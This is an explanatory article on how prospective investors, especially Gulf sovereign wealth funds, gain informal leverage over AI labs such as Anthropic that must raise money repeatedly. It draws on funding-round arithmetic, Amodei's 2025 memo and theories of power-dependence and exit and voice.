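# Informal leverage of prospective investors over AI labs that need repeated funding

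## How AI labs raise money and what rights investors receive

Informal leverage is influence over a company's conduct that comes from something the company hopes to get or fears losing, rather than from a vote, board seat or contract term. Companies that build the most capable AI models very often hope to raise money. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known independent AI labs, have repeatedly sold shares to investors to pay for the computing power their models need.

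Many of those investors have no formal say in how the lab behaves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded in a July 2025 memo defending investment from Gulf states that investors without votes or board seats might still gain influence over his company. Company law gives decision-making power to directors and voting shareholders. An investor outside both groups cannot block a product, dismiss an executive or rewrite a policy, but it can decline to invest again. Whether managers care depends on how much they want its money and on how a young company sells its shares.

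### A funding round in numbers

A funding round is a single sale of new shares by a company to a group of investors at an agreed price. The company receives the money, whereas when an early shareholder sells existing shares, the money goes to that shareholder. Startups name their rounds by letter, from Series A onward.

The company and its investors first agree on a pre-money valuation, which is what the company is worth before the new money arrives. Adding the money raised gives the post-money valuation. Suppose a startup has 8 million shares and a pre-money valuation of $80 million, so each share costs $10. If the investors put in $20 million, the company issues 2 million new shares, the post-money valuation is $100 million, and the investors own 20% of the company. In general, the fraction sold equals the money raised divided by the post-money valuation.

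An early backer who held 800,000 of the original shares, or 10%, still has 800,000 shares after the round, but out of 10 million, so the holding is diluted to 8%. Dilution doesn't change the holding's dollar value at that moment, since 10% of $80 million and 8% of $100 million are both $8 million. It does reduce the backer's portion of future profits and, if the shares vote, of the votes. To stay at 10%, the backer would have to buy 10% of the new shares, known as its pro rata share of the round, for $2 million.

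Press reports do not always specify whether a valuation includes the new investment, and the difference can matter. When the venture firm Spark Capital led Anthropic's Series C in 2023, The Information's *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Raises Funding at $4.1 Billion Valuation* gave the valuation before the investment. Anthropic raised $450 million in the round, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $450M from Spark, Google, Salesforce* (2023). Adding the two figures gives a total close to the $4.5 billion valuation reported in later accounts of the round.

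Spark was the lead investor. A lead investor negotiates the price and main terms with the company and usually commits a large part of the money. Other investors then join on those terms. In very large rounds, several firms share the lead role, as they have at Anthropic.

| Round | Date | Money raised | Post-money valuation | Fraction sold | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | May 2021 | $124 million | $461 million (press figure) | about 27% | Jaan Tallinn |
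| Series F | September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | about 7% | ICONIQ |
| Series G | February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | about 8% | GIC, Coatue |
| Series H | May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | about 7% | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia |

The Series A valuation comes from Business Standard, and the 27% is based on the assumption that this valuation includes the new money. The other fractions were calculated by division and are only approximate.

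Between Anthropic's Series F and Series H, the amount raised grew fivefold, but the percentage of the company sold barely changed because the share price rose about as fast. An investor with 1% of the company before the Series H had to put in another $650 million to keep that 1%. If it bought nothing, its stake fell to about 0.93%. Even established venture firms had to seek extra money at these prices. Menlo Ventures, an early backer, raised a $750 million vehicle for this purpose from its own investors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s US$1.5 trillion debut rewrites venture capital’s playbook*.

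Anthropic's later rounds also had more lead investors. Anthropic named three firms as leaders or co-leaders of its Series F, seven for its Series G (Anthropic, 2026) and ten for its Series H (Anthropic, 2026). Any one of those ten probably could not have dictated the price. Amazon and other large cloud companies had also committed $15 billion of the $65 billion earlier, so that part did not depend on new decisions.

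Some investors buy shares in successive rounds. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), bought into the Series F. Five months later it led the Series G, which GIC (2026) presented as building on the earlier stake, and in May it co-led the Series H. Gulf state funds also took part in all three rounds. After each purchase, GIC was both a shareholder and a prospective investor (anyone whose money a company hopes to receive in a later round, whether or not they already own shares). A company dealing with such a fund therefore has reason to consider the fund's possible future investments as well as its existing stake.

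### The rights that come with the shares

Investors in a private company negotiate rights as well as a price. The terms go into the company's charter, which defines each class of shares, and into separate agreements with the investors.

Shareholders' most familiar right is to vote, which lets them elect directors and approve the largest decisions, such as a merger or a change to the charter. If each share carries one vote, an investor with 10% of the shares has 10% of the votes, which may decide a close contest but cannot win one alone. Voting control means having enough votes to decide matters put to shareholders, regardless of one's share of the company's economic value.

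Investors often get a board seat by leading a funding round. Directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, approve budgets and major contracts, and see internal plans while there is still time to change them. An investor's influence through the seat is limited because its director is only one of several and owes a legal duty to the company and its shareholders in general, not just to the investor who nominated them.

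Some investors also negotiate vetoes over listed decisions. A typical list covers selling the company, issuing shares that rank ahead of the investor's own, and amending the charter in ways that hurt the investor's class of shares. The holders of a class usually exercise the veto by majority vote. The veto applies only to the listed decisions and gives investors no power to set strategy.

Information rights entitle an investor to regular financial statements, a budget and sometimes a meeting with management. They matter because a private company, unlike a listed one, does not have to publish its finances. They give the investor no say in the company's decisions, but an investor who knows when cash will run low also knows when the company will most want its next investment.

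Finally, an investor may have the right to join later rounds, commonly up to its pro rata share. The company must offer the shares, but the investor need not buy them. A company that wants to bind an investor to provide more money needs a separate commitment, and these often carry conditions. Google, for instance, has promised Anthropic a further $20 billion tied to performance targets, Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Both sides can read such targets in the contract, whereas an investor with only a right to join can skip a round without giving a reason.

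Companies can grant these rights separately. Non-voting shares, for example, carry the economic rights of ownership, including any dividends and the gain if the price rises, but no say in shareholder votes. Anthropic gave its largest corporate backers non-voting shares called Class N. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a Class N share becomes an ordinary voting share when its owner sells it. Amazon owns 14.7% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.7%, all of it non-voting, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*.

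Buyers of Anthropic's voting shares also gain little control. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the company's seven founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors. The trust exists to weigh the company's public mission against its owners' financial interests.

Investors have held even fewer board seats at Anthropic. Yasmin Razavi, a partner at Spark, joined the board when her firm led the Series C. The Business Times reported in October 2026 (*Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC*) that Spark was the only venture firm known to have a seat. Spark had invested $75 million in 2023 and owned roughly 0.7% of the company, a stake worth about $7 billion at the Series H price. GIC had invested more than $4.5 billion and owned about 1%. After Anthropic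 listed its shares in November, The Straits Times reported that Razavi was still the only investor on the board.

So an investor's formal power at Anthropic depends far more on when and on what terms it invested than on how much. Spark bargained with a company that had little revenue and that many other venture firms had turned down. The funds that invested in 2025 and 2026 paid vastly more and received less power. No venture firm owned more than 2% in the run-up to the listing. Newcomer's *The Story of Anthropic's Cap Table* cites one person familiar with the rounds who said Anthropic had set out to keep venture firms below that level so that no single investor would have outsized control. This is one person's account, but it fits the holdings.

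### Why the labs keep coming back

A software startup can often stop raising money once its revenue covers the payroll. A frontier AI lab has much higher costs, and it pays most of them before anyone knows what the product will earn. Most of the money goes to compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity that a lab uses first to train a model and then to run it for customers. Better models usually take more training. When Anthropic (2021) announced its Series A, it earmarked the money for "computationally-intensive research", almost two years before it had a product on the market.

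Even after revenue began, it lagged behind costs for a long time. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentary on Anthropic's prospectus, calculates that the company spent about $2.51 on computing for each dollar it earned in the first quarter of 2025. Over the first half of that year, it spent $2.33 billion on computing and earned $1.16 billion in revenue. When Amodei wrote his memo in July, the company could not have paid for its computing out of sales, and the $13 billion Series F was still two months away.

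By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending 48 cents on compute per dollar of revenue, Parekh calculated, and it made its first quarterly operating profit, of $974 million. It had an operating loss of $567 million the following quarter, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. The common explanation for the constant fundraising, that computing costs exceed revenue, was therefore right for 2025 but incomplete a year later. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic still held $131.7 billion of the $141.1 billion it had raised.

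Anthropic needs to raise money now because of the size of its spending commitments. A lab cannot buy a large data center at short notice, so it reserves capacity years in advance, based on a guess about demand. Parekh puts Anthropic's future commitments at about $800 billion. Hindustan Times reported that the company must pay part of that whether or not it uses the machines: at least $114.5 billion to Google through 2033, $110 billion to Amazon through 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Together, those three sums are about twice the money Anthropic had in hand, though the payments are spread over many years and revenue will cover much of the cost if it keeps growing.

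Suppose a lab expects its revenue to grow tenfold in a year and orders capacity to match, but revenue grows only fivefold. It has then ordered twice what its customers will pay for. Amodei said on a podcast early in 2026 that a miss of this size, or being wrong by one year about the timing, would be enough to bankrupt the company. Money from selling shares is well suited to covering such an error because the company doesn't have to pay shareholders by a fixed date, as it does lenders and landlords. The more of this money a lab holds, the more capacity it can safely order. An investor who refuses a round may therefore limit how large a model the lab is willing to plan for, even though the lab can still pay its staff.

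OpenAI raised less than it had first aimed for in its latest round and told shareholders that it expected to seek more, Business Standard reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic raised a further $107 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Even so, analysts at Goldman Sachs, one of the banks that managed the sale, expect 2030 to be the first full year in which the company brings in more cash than it spends.

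## Amodei's case for taking Gulf money while expecting some influence

Anthropic first had to take a position on Gulf investors because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. FTX had bought Anthropic shares for $500 million in 2021, a year before it collapsed. In February 2024 a US judge allowed FTX's estate to sell the shares to help repay the exchange's customers. The shares were 7.84% of Anthropic and worth about $1 billion, according to Dunya News' *Anthropic weighs slate of sovereign wealth funds*.

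### The Saudi refusal and the FTX sale

CNBC reported in March 2024, citing anonymous sources, that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers. One source said Anthropic's executives had cited national security, according to The Block. The founders could enforce the decision because they had the power to reject a buyer, although they took no part in finding one, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors* explained.

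Anthropic's refusal covered only Saudi Arabia. CryptoRank reported that the company did not plan to challenge other sovereign wealth funds, including Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund that was considering a purchase. Later accounts have overstated the refusal. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026), for instance, reported that Anthropic had at first ruled out money from the whole region. CNBC's sources gave no reason for treating Saudi and Emirati money differently, but one possible reason is ties to China. G42, a large Emirati technology company, had recently cut its Chinese ties, and GZERO Media quoted an observer who had not yet seen any Saudi firm forced to make that choice.

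The estate then sold about two-thirds of its stake, 29.5 million shares, to 24 buyers for $884 million. The largest buyer was an Abu Dhabi company, ATIC Third International Investment, which paid $500 million for 16.6 million shares, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* connected ATIC to Mubadala. ATIC bought 56% of the shares in that sale, but only about 37% of FTX's original stake, or roughly 3% of Anthropic. FTX had paid the same amount for its entire stake three years earlier.

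ATIC's $500 million went to the FTX estate, not to Anthropic, and paid for none of Anthropic's computing power. Some reports have confused this. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, wrote that Anthropic had accepted a buyout of its 8% stake in FTX, when it was FTX that owned a stake in Anthropic. The mistake makes the sale look like an earlier case of Anthropic taking Emirati funding. The sale did make an Abu Dhabi state investor an Anthropic shareholder more than a year before Anthropic sought Gulf money itself.

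### What Amodei told his staff

Amodei told employees in a Slack message that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Oladimeji (2025), in *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments*, dates the message to July 20, 2025. Wired obtained it, and other outlets quoted from it. Anthropic's latest funding round, in March, had raised $3.5 billion, according to The American Bazaar, and the company was already discussing a much larger one.

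Put in order, with his own words where they matter most, Amodei's argument runs as follows:

1. Staying at the frontier, among the labs with the most capable models, takes very large sums of money.
2. The Gulf has such sums, "easily $100B or more". That is nearly thirty times what Anthropic had raised in March.
3. A "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment" would give the Gulf states no control over Anthropic.
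4. They would gain some influence all the same. The "implicit promise of investing in future rounds" could give them "some soft power" and make their requests a bit harder to resist.
5. The very largest investments might be hard to get without concessions.
6. Anthropic should therefore find out how much it can raise without conceding anything, "and then hold firm if they ask".

Amodei described to the employees most likely to object how Gulf investors could have power without votes. A chief executive defending a passive investment would normally argue only that investors without votes have no power. Amodei claimed only that they could have "some" soft power, and did not suggest that a Gulf fund could dictate to Anthropic.

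The argument also assumes that the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier, which Amodei had no need to spell out to his own staff. A reader who doubts this can accept all six steps and conclude only that Gulf money is good for Anthropic. Amodei did acknowledge a downside for everyone else. He wrote that the investment would enrich "dictators" and that he was not thrilled about it, but he thought a company could hardly operate on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

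The first step in Amodei's argument was sound when he wrote it, since Anthropic was then spending about twice its revenue on computing. It is less clear whether so much of the money had to come from the Gulf. Anthropic raised $108 billion in its next three rounds, mostly from outside the Gulf, and that was more than the minimum Amodei gave for all the capital in the region. Anthropic named 37 investors besides Microsoft and Nvidia when it announced its Series G, and only two were Gulf state funds. At the end of June 2026, it still held most of what it had raised.

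Anthropic could probably have managed without Gulf money, but Amodei couldn't have known that in July 2025. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about fourteen times the figure for a year earlier, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, and few people plan on growth like that. A company that turns down a large investor before a funding round also doesn't know who will replace that investor.

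### Why a data center worried him more than a shareholder

The concession Amodei feared most was a large training cluster in the Gulf, a data center where many thousands of chips work together on building a single model. According to Tangermann's *Leaked Slack Messages Show CEO of “Ethical AI” Startup Anthropic*, he distinguished between taking money from the region and building infrastructure there. He told staff that putting key AI hardware in the hands of authoritarian governments was dangerous, because AI would probably become the most powerful technology in the world and these governments could use it to gain military dominance or leverage over democracies.

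A cluster stands on the host government's territory and runs on its electricity, so the government could demand a share of the computing time, cut the power during a dispute or, in a crisis, seize the machines and train its own models. It might also find a way to copy the models already on them. A shareholder without votes can do none of this. It gets a financial return, which the Gulf funds can find in many other places. The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, manages more than $580 billion, according to Darasha, so even a very good return on Anthropic would change little about what Qatar can afford.

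Advanced chips were harder to get because the US government controlled their export. In May 2025, Saudi Arabia secured the right to import 18,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips while pledging to invest up to $1 trillion in the United States, according to Phenomenal World's *Issue 1, June 2026* (2026).

Amodei gave another reason to fear autocrats having powerful AI in a later essay that Platformer quoted. Autocrats today depend on people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, but an autocrat with capable enough AI would not need them. This worry is about who can run the technology, so it applies far more directly to autocrats controlling a computing cluster than to their receiving dividends.

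Amodei also supported selling Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to customers in the Gulf. He called this "pure positive" as long as Anthropic built no data centers there and enforced its usage policy.

It is reasonable to think, as Amodei did, that an AI cluster in the Gulf would be worse than a Gulf shareholding in Anthropic, but the shareholding could lead to the cluster. Gulf governments wanted AI infrastructure at home, so a Gulf investor with some soft power might well use it to ask for a cluster, the thing Amodei most wanted to withhold. His ranking supports taking the money only if Anthropic can still refuse the cluster afterwards.

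### The race he blamed

Amodei would have preferred that no lab take the money. He described a "race to the bottom" in which companies gained a lot by getting ever closer to the Gulf states. He wrote that collective attempts to stop this had failed and that Anthropic was now "stuck with it as an individual company".

Labs deciding whether to take Gulf money face a standard collective-action problem. Suppose two labs can each accept or refuse the money, and each lab's outcome is scored from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If both refuse, neither falls behind and neither has a new investor to please, so each scores 3. If both accept, neither gains on the other and both have a new investor to please, so each scores 2. If only one accepts, it pulls ahead and scores 4, while the other scores 1. Each lab therefore does better by accepting whatever the other does, scoring 4 instead of 3 if the other refuses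 and 2 instead of 1 if the other accepts. Both accept and score 2, but a ban that bound them both would give each a 3.

The Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which set detailed limits on exports of US chips, had been something like a partial ban on paper. It restricted what a lab could offer a Gulf fund's government in return for investment, though it did not stop the lab from selling shares to the fund. President Trump rescinded the framework on the day he arrived in Riyadh in May 2025, according to Phenomenal World. Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang accompanied him, Kurko noted, and Anthropic was absent. After the rescission, a lab that wanted to keep clusters out of the Gulf had to rely more on its own refusal.

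Amodei was right that his rivals were taking Gulf money. An Emirati state-owned investor backed OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate data center project in January 2025. The QIA, Oman's sovereign fund and the Saudi prince Alwaleed's Kingdom Holding bought into Musk's lab, xAI, in December 2024, according to Fortune (2026). The Saudi-backed company Humain later added $3 billion. If Anthropic had refused Gulf money, the Gulf states would still have owned parts of two leading labs.

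But the same reasoning would justify far more than Amodei wanted. Every step of the example still works if "build a cluster in the Gulf" replaces "accept Gulf money". The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Nvidia and others are working with G42 on a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. A lab that declines to build there is therefore giving up an advantage its rivals have taken. Amodei still declined, writing that Anthropic should make up some of its disadvantage "while remaining less objectionable". Since competition with rivals is a reason to do both, his argument separates the money from the cluster by his estimate of the harm each would do.

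The scores also leave out any effect that one lab's refusal might have on the rules. Anthropic's campaign for strict chip export controls set it against Nvidia and Microsoft in 2025, as Combs (2026) recalled in *Abu Dhabi's MGX participates in Anthropic's $30 billion Series G funding*. A lab that turns down Gulf money is in a better position to ask Congress to keep everyone else from taking it. Nobody can say how much that would have helped in 2025, but it was probably not much, with the administration in Washington courting Gulf investment.

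### What the Gulf funds bought

Six weeks after the memo, Qatar became a shareholder. The table lists the known purchases by Gulf state investors, including the FTX shares.

| Date | Sale | Who received the money | Gulf state buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | FTX's shares, first two-thirds ($884 million) | FTX's estate | ATIC, linked to Mubadala |
| September 2025 | Series F ($13 billion) | Anthropic | QIA |
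| February 2026 | Series G ($30 billion) | Anthropic | MGX (co-leader), QIA |
| May 2026 | Series H ($65 billion) | Anthropic | MGX, QIA |
| November 2026 | Stock market listing | Anthropic | MGX |

The National also counted the Abu Dhabi Investment Council among Anthropic's major backers. No Saudi state fund appears among the buyers in these accounts, so the 2024 refusal may still be in effect.

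The QIA invested for commercial reasons, according to a person familiar with the deal cited in Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic’s record $13B funding round* (2025). It saw Anthropic as a leader in AI for businesses and in code generation, and it regarded large language models as basic infrastructure, like mobile networks. MGX is an Abu Dhabi technology investor that Mubadala and G42 launched in 2024, and its chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. When MGX joined the Series H, it praised Anthropic's computing capacity, products and spending on safety research, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX touts participation in Anthropic's $65bn Series H funding* (2026).

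How much MGX invested is unclear. Shortly before the Series G, Bloomberg's sources expected it to invest hundreds of millions of dollars, according to ServerNews' *MGX из ОАЭ готова вложить сотни миллионов долларов в Anthropic*. But MGX told The National that it had gained about $20 billion. Anthropic's value rose roughly four- or fivefold between the Series G in February and its first day of trading, so even $1 billion invested in that round would have gained only about $3 billion or $4 billion. MGX therefore either invested far more than those sources expected or had bought earlier at much lower prices.

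Most accounts of MGX's investment begin with the Series G, but Gulf News' *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* supports an earlier purchase, reporting that MGX already held a stake when it co-led that round. The stake could have come from the old FTX shares, since Mubadala helped found MGX, though Gulf News did not make that connection. The holding has gained $20 billion, so it is worth more than that, or over 1% of a company that listed at around $1.5 trillion. An MGX spokesperson told The National that the firm was now one of Anthropic's largest institutional investors.

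Anthropic's leaders have said little in public about sovereign money since the memo leaked. ServerNews reported that Amodei met MGX's representatives on a Middle East tour in October 2025 to discuss more funding. In May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper arguing that democracies, not authoritarian governments, must lead in AI. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) pointed out that the paper didn't mention Anthropic's own Gulf shareholders. Anthropic declined to comment on that article.

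### What critics say, and the best replies

Critics most often accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy, disputing the idea that a purely financial stake leaves its principles intact. In 2024 Amodei had written that democracies need to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quoted that statement alongside the memo. The Intercept developed the criticism furthest, describing the UAE as a state without political parties, a free press or open elections and noting that Freedom House, which rates political freedom, gives it 18 points out of 100. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that the UAE resembles China in its use of AI for surveillance. He took Anthropic's Abu Dhabi shareholder as a sign that the company's talk of democracy was a cynical policy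 position that helps AI companies avoid regulation.

Amodei warned staff that accusations of hypocrisy would be a "Comms Headache" and said the people making them understood the issues poorly. A better reply is that his 2024 essay was about who sets the terms for AI, which a shareholder with no votes cannot do. He had objected only to investors directing a company, not to their profiting from it.

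Anthropic's record on chip exports counts against Tokson's suspicion of cynicism. The company kept supporting export controls even though this annoyed Nvidia, its supplier. Amodei has also called for more regulation of AI, which would be an unlikely way to avoid it. But export controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so self-interest could also explain its support for them.

Amodei's own concession weakens this reply, though. If future rounds give Gulf funds some soft power, the funds have a small part in setting the terms, and the more soft power they have, the stronger the charge of hypocrisy becomes. The Saudi refusal also complicates his case. In 2024 Anthropic treated a proposed Saudi purchase of its shares as a matter of national security, even though the stake was less than 8% and the seller was a third party. Either a passive stake can be dangerous if the wrong investor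 holds it, in which case the memo's defenders have not said enough about who the investors are, or Anthropic changed its mind.

The Intercept also raised a question about Amodei's condition on sales to the region, citing internet records showing that both G42 and MGX had set up their systems so staff could use Anthropic's tools. Researchers and journalists have tied G42 to ToTok, a messaging app that the Emirati government reportedly used for spying. The records don't show how anyone used Claude, and G42 may use it for ordinary office work. But Anthropic would find it harder to enforce its usage policy against G42, which helped found MGX, one of Anthropic's larger investors.

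Another worry is that Amodei's rule of taking as much as possible without concessions sets no upper limit. A fund could invest a modest sum with no conditions, then increasingly larger ones, and Anthropic could accept each in good conscience. At some point it may be planning its data centers on the assumption that the fund will invest again, and by Amodei's own account the largest sums are the most likely to come with requests. The purchases since 2025 fit the first part of this scenario. The QIA went from one round to three, and MGX bought in two rounds and then again at the listing.

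A larger Gulf stake did not necessarily make Anthropic more dependent on Gulf money, however, because other investors were buying more too. The Series G began as a plan to raise $10 billion and ended at $30 billion because so many investors wanted to join. The Intercept, though critical, thought the Emirati stake was probably small and its influence limited. "Small" looks doubtful for a holding worth over $20 billion, but "limited" may still be right. An investor's leverage depends on how much Anthropic needs its next investment, and by 2026 Anthropic needed any single investor's money much less than in July 2025. Amodei could not count on this when he set the rule, and a lab with slower sales might have become dependent on its investors while following the same rule.

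The strongest objection to Amodei's plan is that it takes the money first and leaves refusing any demands until later. A lab that turns a fund away at the outset loses one investment, but a lab that refuses the fund's demands afterwards may lose an investment it has already budgeted for, at a time the fund chooses. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a summary of a post whose author expected Anthropic's governance and investment structures to give way under real pressure. Amodei intended to refuse such demands, but whether Anthropic could do so depends on what other money it could find.

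In Amodei's favor, he made the promise in writing to a workforce that cares about it, and the leak then made it public. If Anthropic announces a training cluster in Abu Dhabi, its employees can cite that promise against him. There is also some evidence that he can disagree with people who fund him. Microsoft and Nvidia both invested in the Series G despite their quarrel with Anthropic over chip exports, and in a June 2026 interview Amodei was still calling for controls on chip sales to China, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代：AI指数级增长中的安全红线与文明契约* (2026). The comparison with a sovereign fund is loose, however, because those investors also sell Anthropic computing power and had their own reasons to stay on good terms.

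Amodei's promise to refuse applies only to requests that investors make. Even if a fund never asks for anything, someone at Anthropic may soften a report on Emirati surveillance, or not write it at all, because a funding round is two months away.

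## What informal leverage is and what it requires

An investor can affect what an AI lab does without asking for anything, as when an employee drops a report because a funding round is near. Company law has no category for this, and social scientists have long disagreed about what to call it. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) criticized research on local politics for confusing power, force, influence and authority. Arguments about investors in AI labs can make the same mistake, because a lab may do what an investor wants for many reasons.

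Informal leverage depends on what a company wants and believes, because no vote, board seat or contract term backs it. A prospective investor has it if the company wants the investor's money, the investor is free to withhold it, and the company believes its own conduct could affect the investor's choice. That belief may be mistaken. A lab that wrongly thinks a fund hates bad publicity will still try to avoid such publicity, and the fund may never learn that it had this influence.

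### Other reasons a lab might do what an investor wants

Suppose a lab has drafted a report on how governments use AI for surveillance. A sovereign wealth fund that the lab expects to invest in its next funding round doesn't want the report published, and the lab shelves it. Whether the fund used informal leverage depends on why the lab shelved the report.

If the fund has a seat on the lab's board and its director helped vote the report down, the fund used a formal right. It would keep that right even if everyone knew it would never invest again. An investor can have both formal and informal influence, and a board may listen more carefully to a director who also controls a future investment than to the other directors.

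The fund might instead have signed an agreement to pay only if the lab publishes nothing about surveillance. This would be an explicit condition, like the performance targets attached to part of the money that Google has promised Anthropic. A lab that meets such a term can demand the money, while a lab responding to informal leverage can't and never learns how much compliance would have been enough. *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971), by the political scientist David Baldwin, treats explicitness as a matter of degree. Someone making a demand can leave the other side to guess about a reward, guarantee it, or do something in between. The natural place to draw the line is the written agreement, so a fund manager's spoken remark that investing would become difficult still counts as informal.

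Persuasion is harder to separate from leverage. The fund's analysts might have shown the lab that the report got its facts wrong. One test is whether the same argument would have worked if it had come from someone with no money to offer. Often the influence is part leverage and part persuasion, because the prospect of money gets an investor an hour with the chief executive, who is then convinced by a good argument.

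Labs also choose investors who already agree with them. A lab that never meant to write about surveillance may look for funds that prefer its silence, in which case the investors didn't cause that silence. When Anthropic refused Saudi buyers in 2024, it was choosing who could own its shares before any such owner could ask for a favor. Agreement between a lab and its backers is therefore weak evidence that the backers influenced it. A change of course after a particular fund became a possible investor would be stronger evidence.

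Finally, the lab may have shelved the report because it needed the authors to work on a product. Nearly all investors pay more for a company whose revenue is growing, so a lab that must raise money is under pressure to grow whoever its investors are. This commercial pressure may well affect labs more than any single fund's wishes do. It isn't informal leverage in the sense used here, because it doesn't depend on the risk that a particular investor will leave. Evidence that fundraising makes labs hurry is therefore not evidence that a Gulf fund could get a report withdrawn. The distinction is less clear when all the likely investors share a more specific wish. If they all disliked the report, the lab could not avoid the pressure by replacing one with another, and together they would have the same effect as a single very large investor.

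### Power as the other side's dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson worked out the basic theory of this kind of power in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He argued that power belongs to a relationship, and he objected to calling a person or group "powerful" without specifying over whom. In his theory, the power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A. B's dependence rises with how much B wants something A can provide, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere, allowing for the drawbacks of switching.

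In one of his examples, a home builder depends more on a loan agency if he badly wants to build, and less if other agencies will lend. The account doesn't include the agency's wealth. A sovereign fund with $500 billion has no power over a lab that doesn't need to raise money, while a much smaller fund may have a good deal of power if a lab can't finish its round without it.

Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance in B that A could overcome, whether or not A ever tries. He did not confine power to one subject, so a lab's need for an investor's money could give the investor a say over its research, hiring or public statements as well as its finances.

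Dependence is usually mutual. An investor that wants a stake in a leading AI lab has only a few to choose from, so it also depends on the lab. Emerson called the difference between the two sides' power the "power advantage," and it can favor the lab. He added that when two parties badly need each other, each can get a lot from the other even if their power is equal. A lab in the stronger position on price may therefore still concede something it cares little about.

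The balance can shift without either side doing anything to the other. Emerson described two children who have only each other to play with and take turns choosing the game. A third child moves in and befriends one of them, who now has an alternative playmate. Emerson predicted that the befriended child would gradually dominate the one left out, perhaps without any of the three understanding why. An AI lab is in the left-out child's position when a fund that used to back only that lab starts investing in a rival.

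Emerson listed four ways to correct an imbalance, and each has a counterpart for a lab:

1. The weaker side can want less. A lab could plan smaller models and raise less money.
2. It can find other sources, such as new investors.
3. It can make the stronger side want the relationship more, often by offering status. A fund that enjoys being known as an early backer of a famous lab has something to lose.
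4. It can join with others to deny the stronger side its alternatives. If all the leading labs refused Gulf money together, a Gulf fund couldn't turn to a more willing one.

Amodei complained in his 2025 memo that collective attempts of this last kind had failed.

In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied these ideas to companies, examining how outside constraints shape what organizations do. Their approach is known as resource dependence theory. According to *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, lecture notes by the higher education scholar Ozan Jaquette, they made dependence a matter of how important the resource is, how few alternatives exist, and how much discretion the supplier has over it. Emerson had left discretion in the background. Every organization needs electricity, but the power company normally can't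 refuse to sell it, so it has little power over its customers. Equity investors have plenty of discretion over whether to join a round.

Pfeffer and Salancik also distinguished a resource's size from its criticality, which they measured by whether the organization could keep functioning without it. Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, stresses that a critical resource may be a very small part of what an organization uses. The last $3 billion of a $30 billion round could be critical if a lab needs the full amount to sign for a data center, but would hardly matter if the lab were going to leave it in the bank.

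Scholars disagree somewhat about how far to trust the theory. Nienhüser judged it well confirmed by empirical research, but noted that Pfeffer and Salancik described the ways an organization can respond to a demand without predicting when it will comply or resist. Wry et al. (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, addressed a concern they traced to Pfeffer himself, that the theory had become little more than an appealing metaphor. The theory is a good guide to where investors might have leverage, but it does not reliably show how much they have over a given lab.

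### Leaving and complaining

The other half of the theory comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which asks what people do when a company, club or state they belong to gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and press for improvement, which he called voice. A shareholder in a listed company can exit by selling. Selling a stake in a private company is harder, so the most practical form of exit for an investor in a private AI lab is to decline to invest in the next funding round.

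Hirschman thought voice mattered most to people who could not easily leave. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns his idea into a game and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In the game, a government takes something from a citizen, who can accept the loss, leave, or protest at some cost to herself. If she protests, the government either returns what it took or ignores her. If it ignores her, she then leaves or stays.

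Solving the game backward from its last move shows that the government gives way to a protest only if the citizen would otherwise leave and it values her continued support more than what it took. If leaving would make her worse off, the government can safely ignore her. It can also ignore a citizen who is ready to leave if it doesn't value her support much. Being able to leave is therefore necessary for influence but not sufficient.

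If we compare the lab to a government and the investor to a citizen, the investor's support is its money for the next round. The investor has leverage only if the lab needs that money and the investor has somewhere better to put it. Without a better option, the investor can't credibly threaten to withhold the money, even if the lab badly needs it.

### Threats, hints and anticipated compliance

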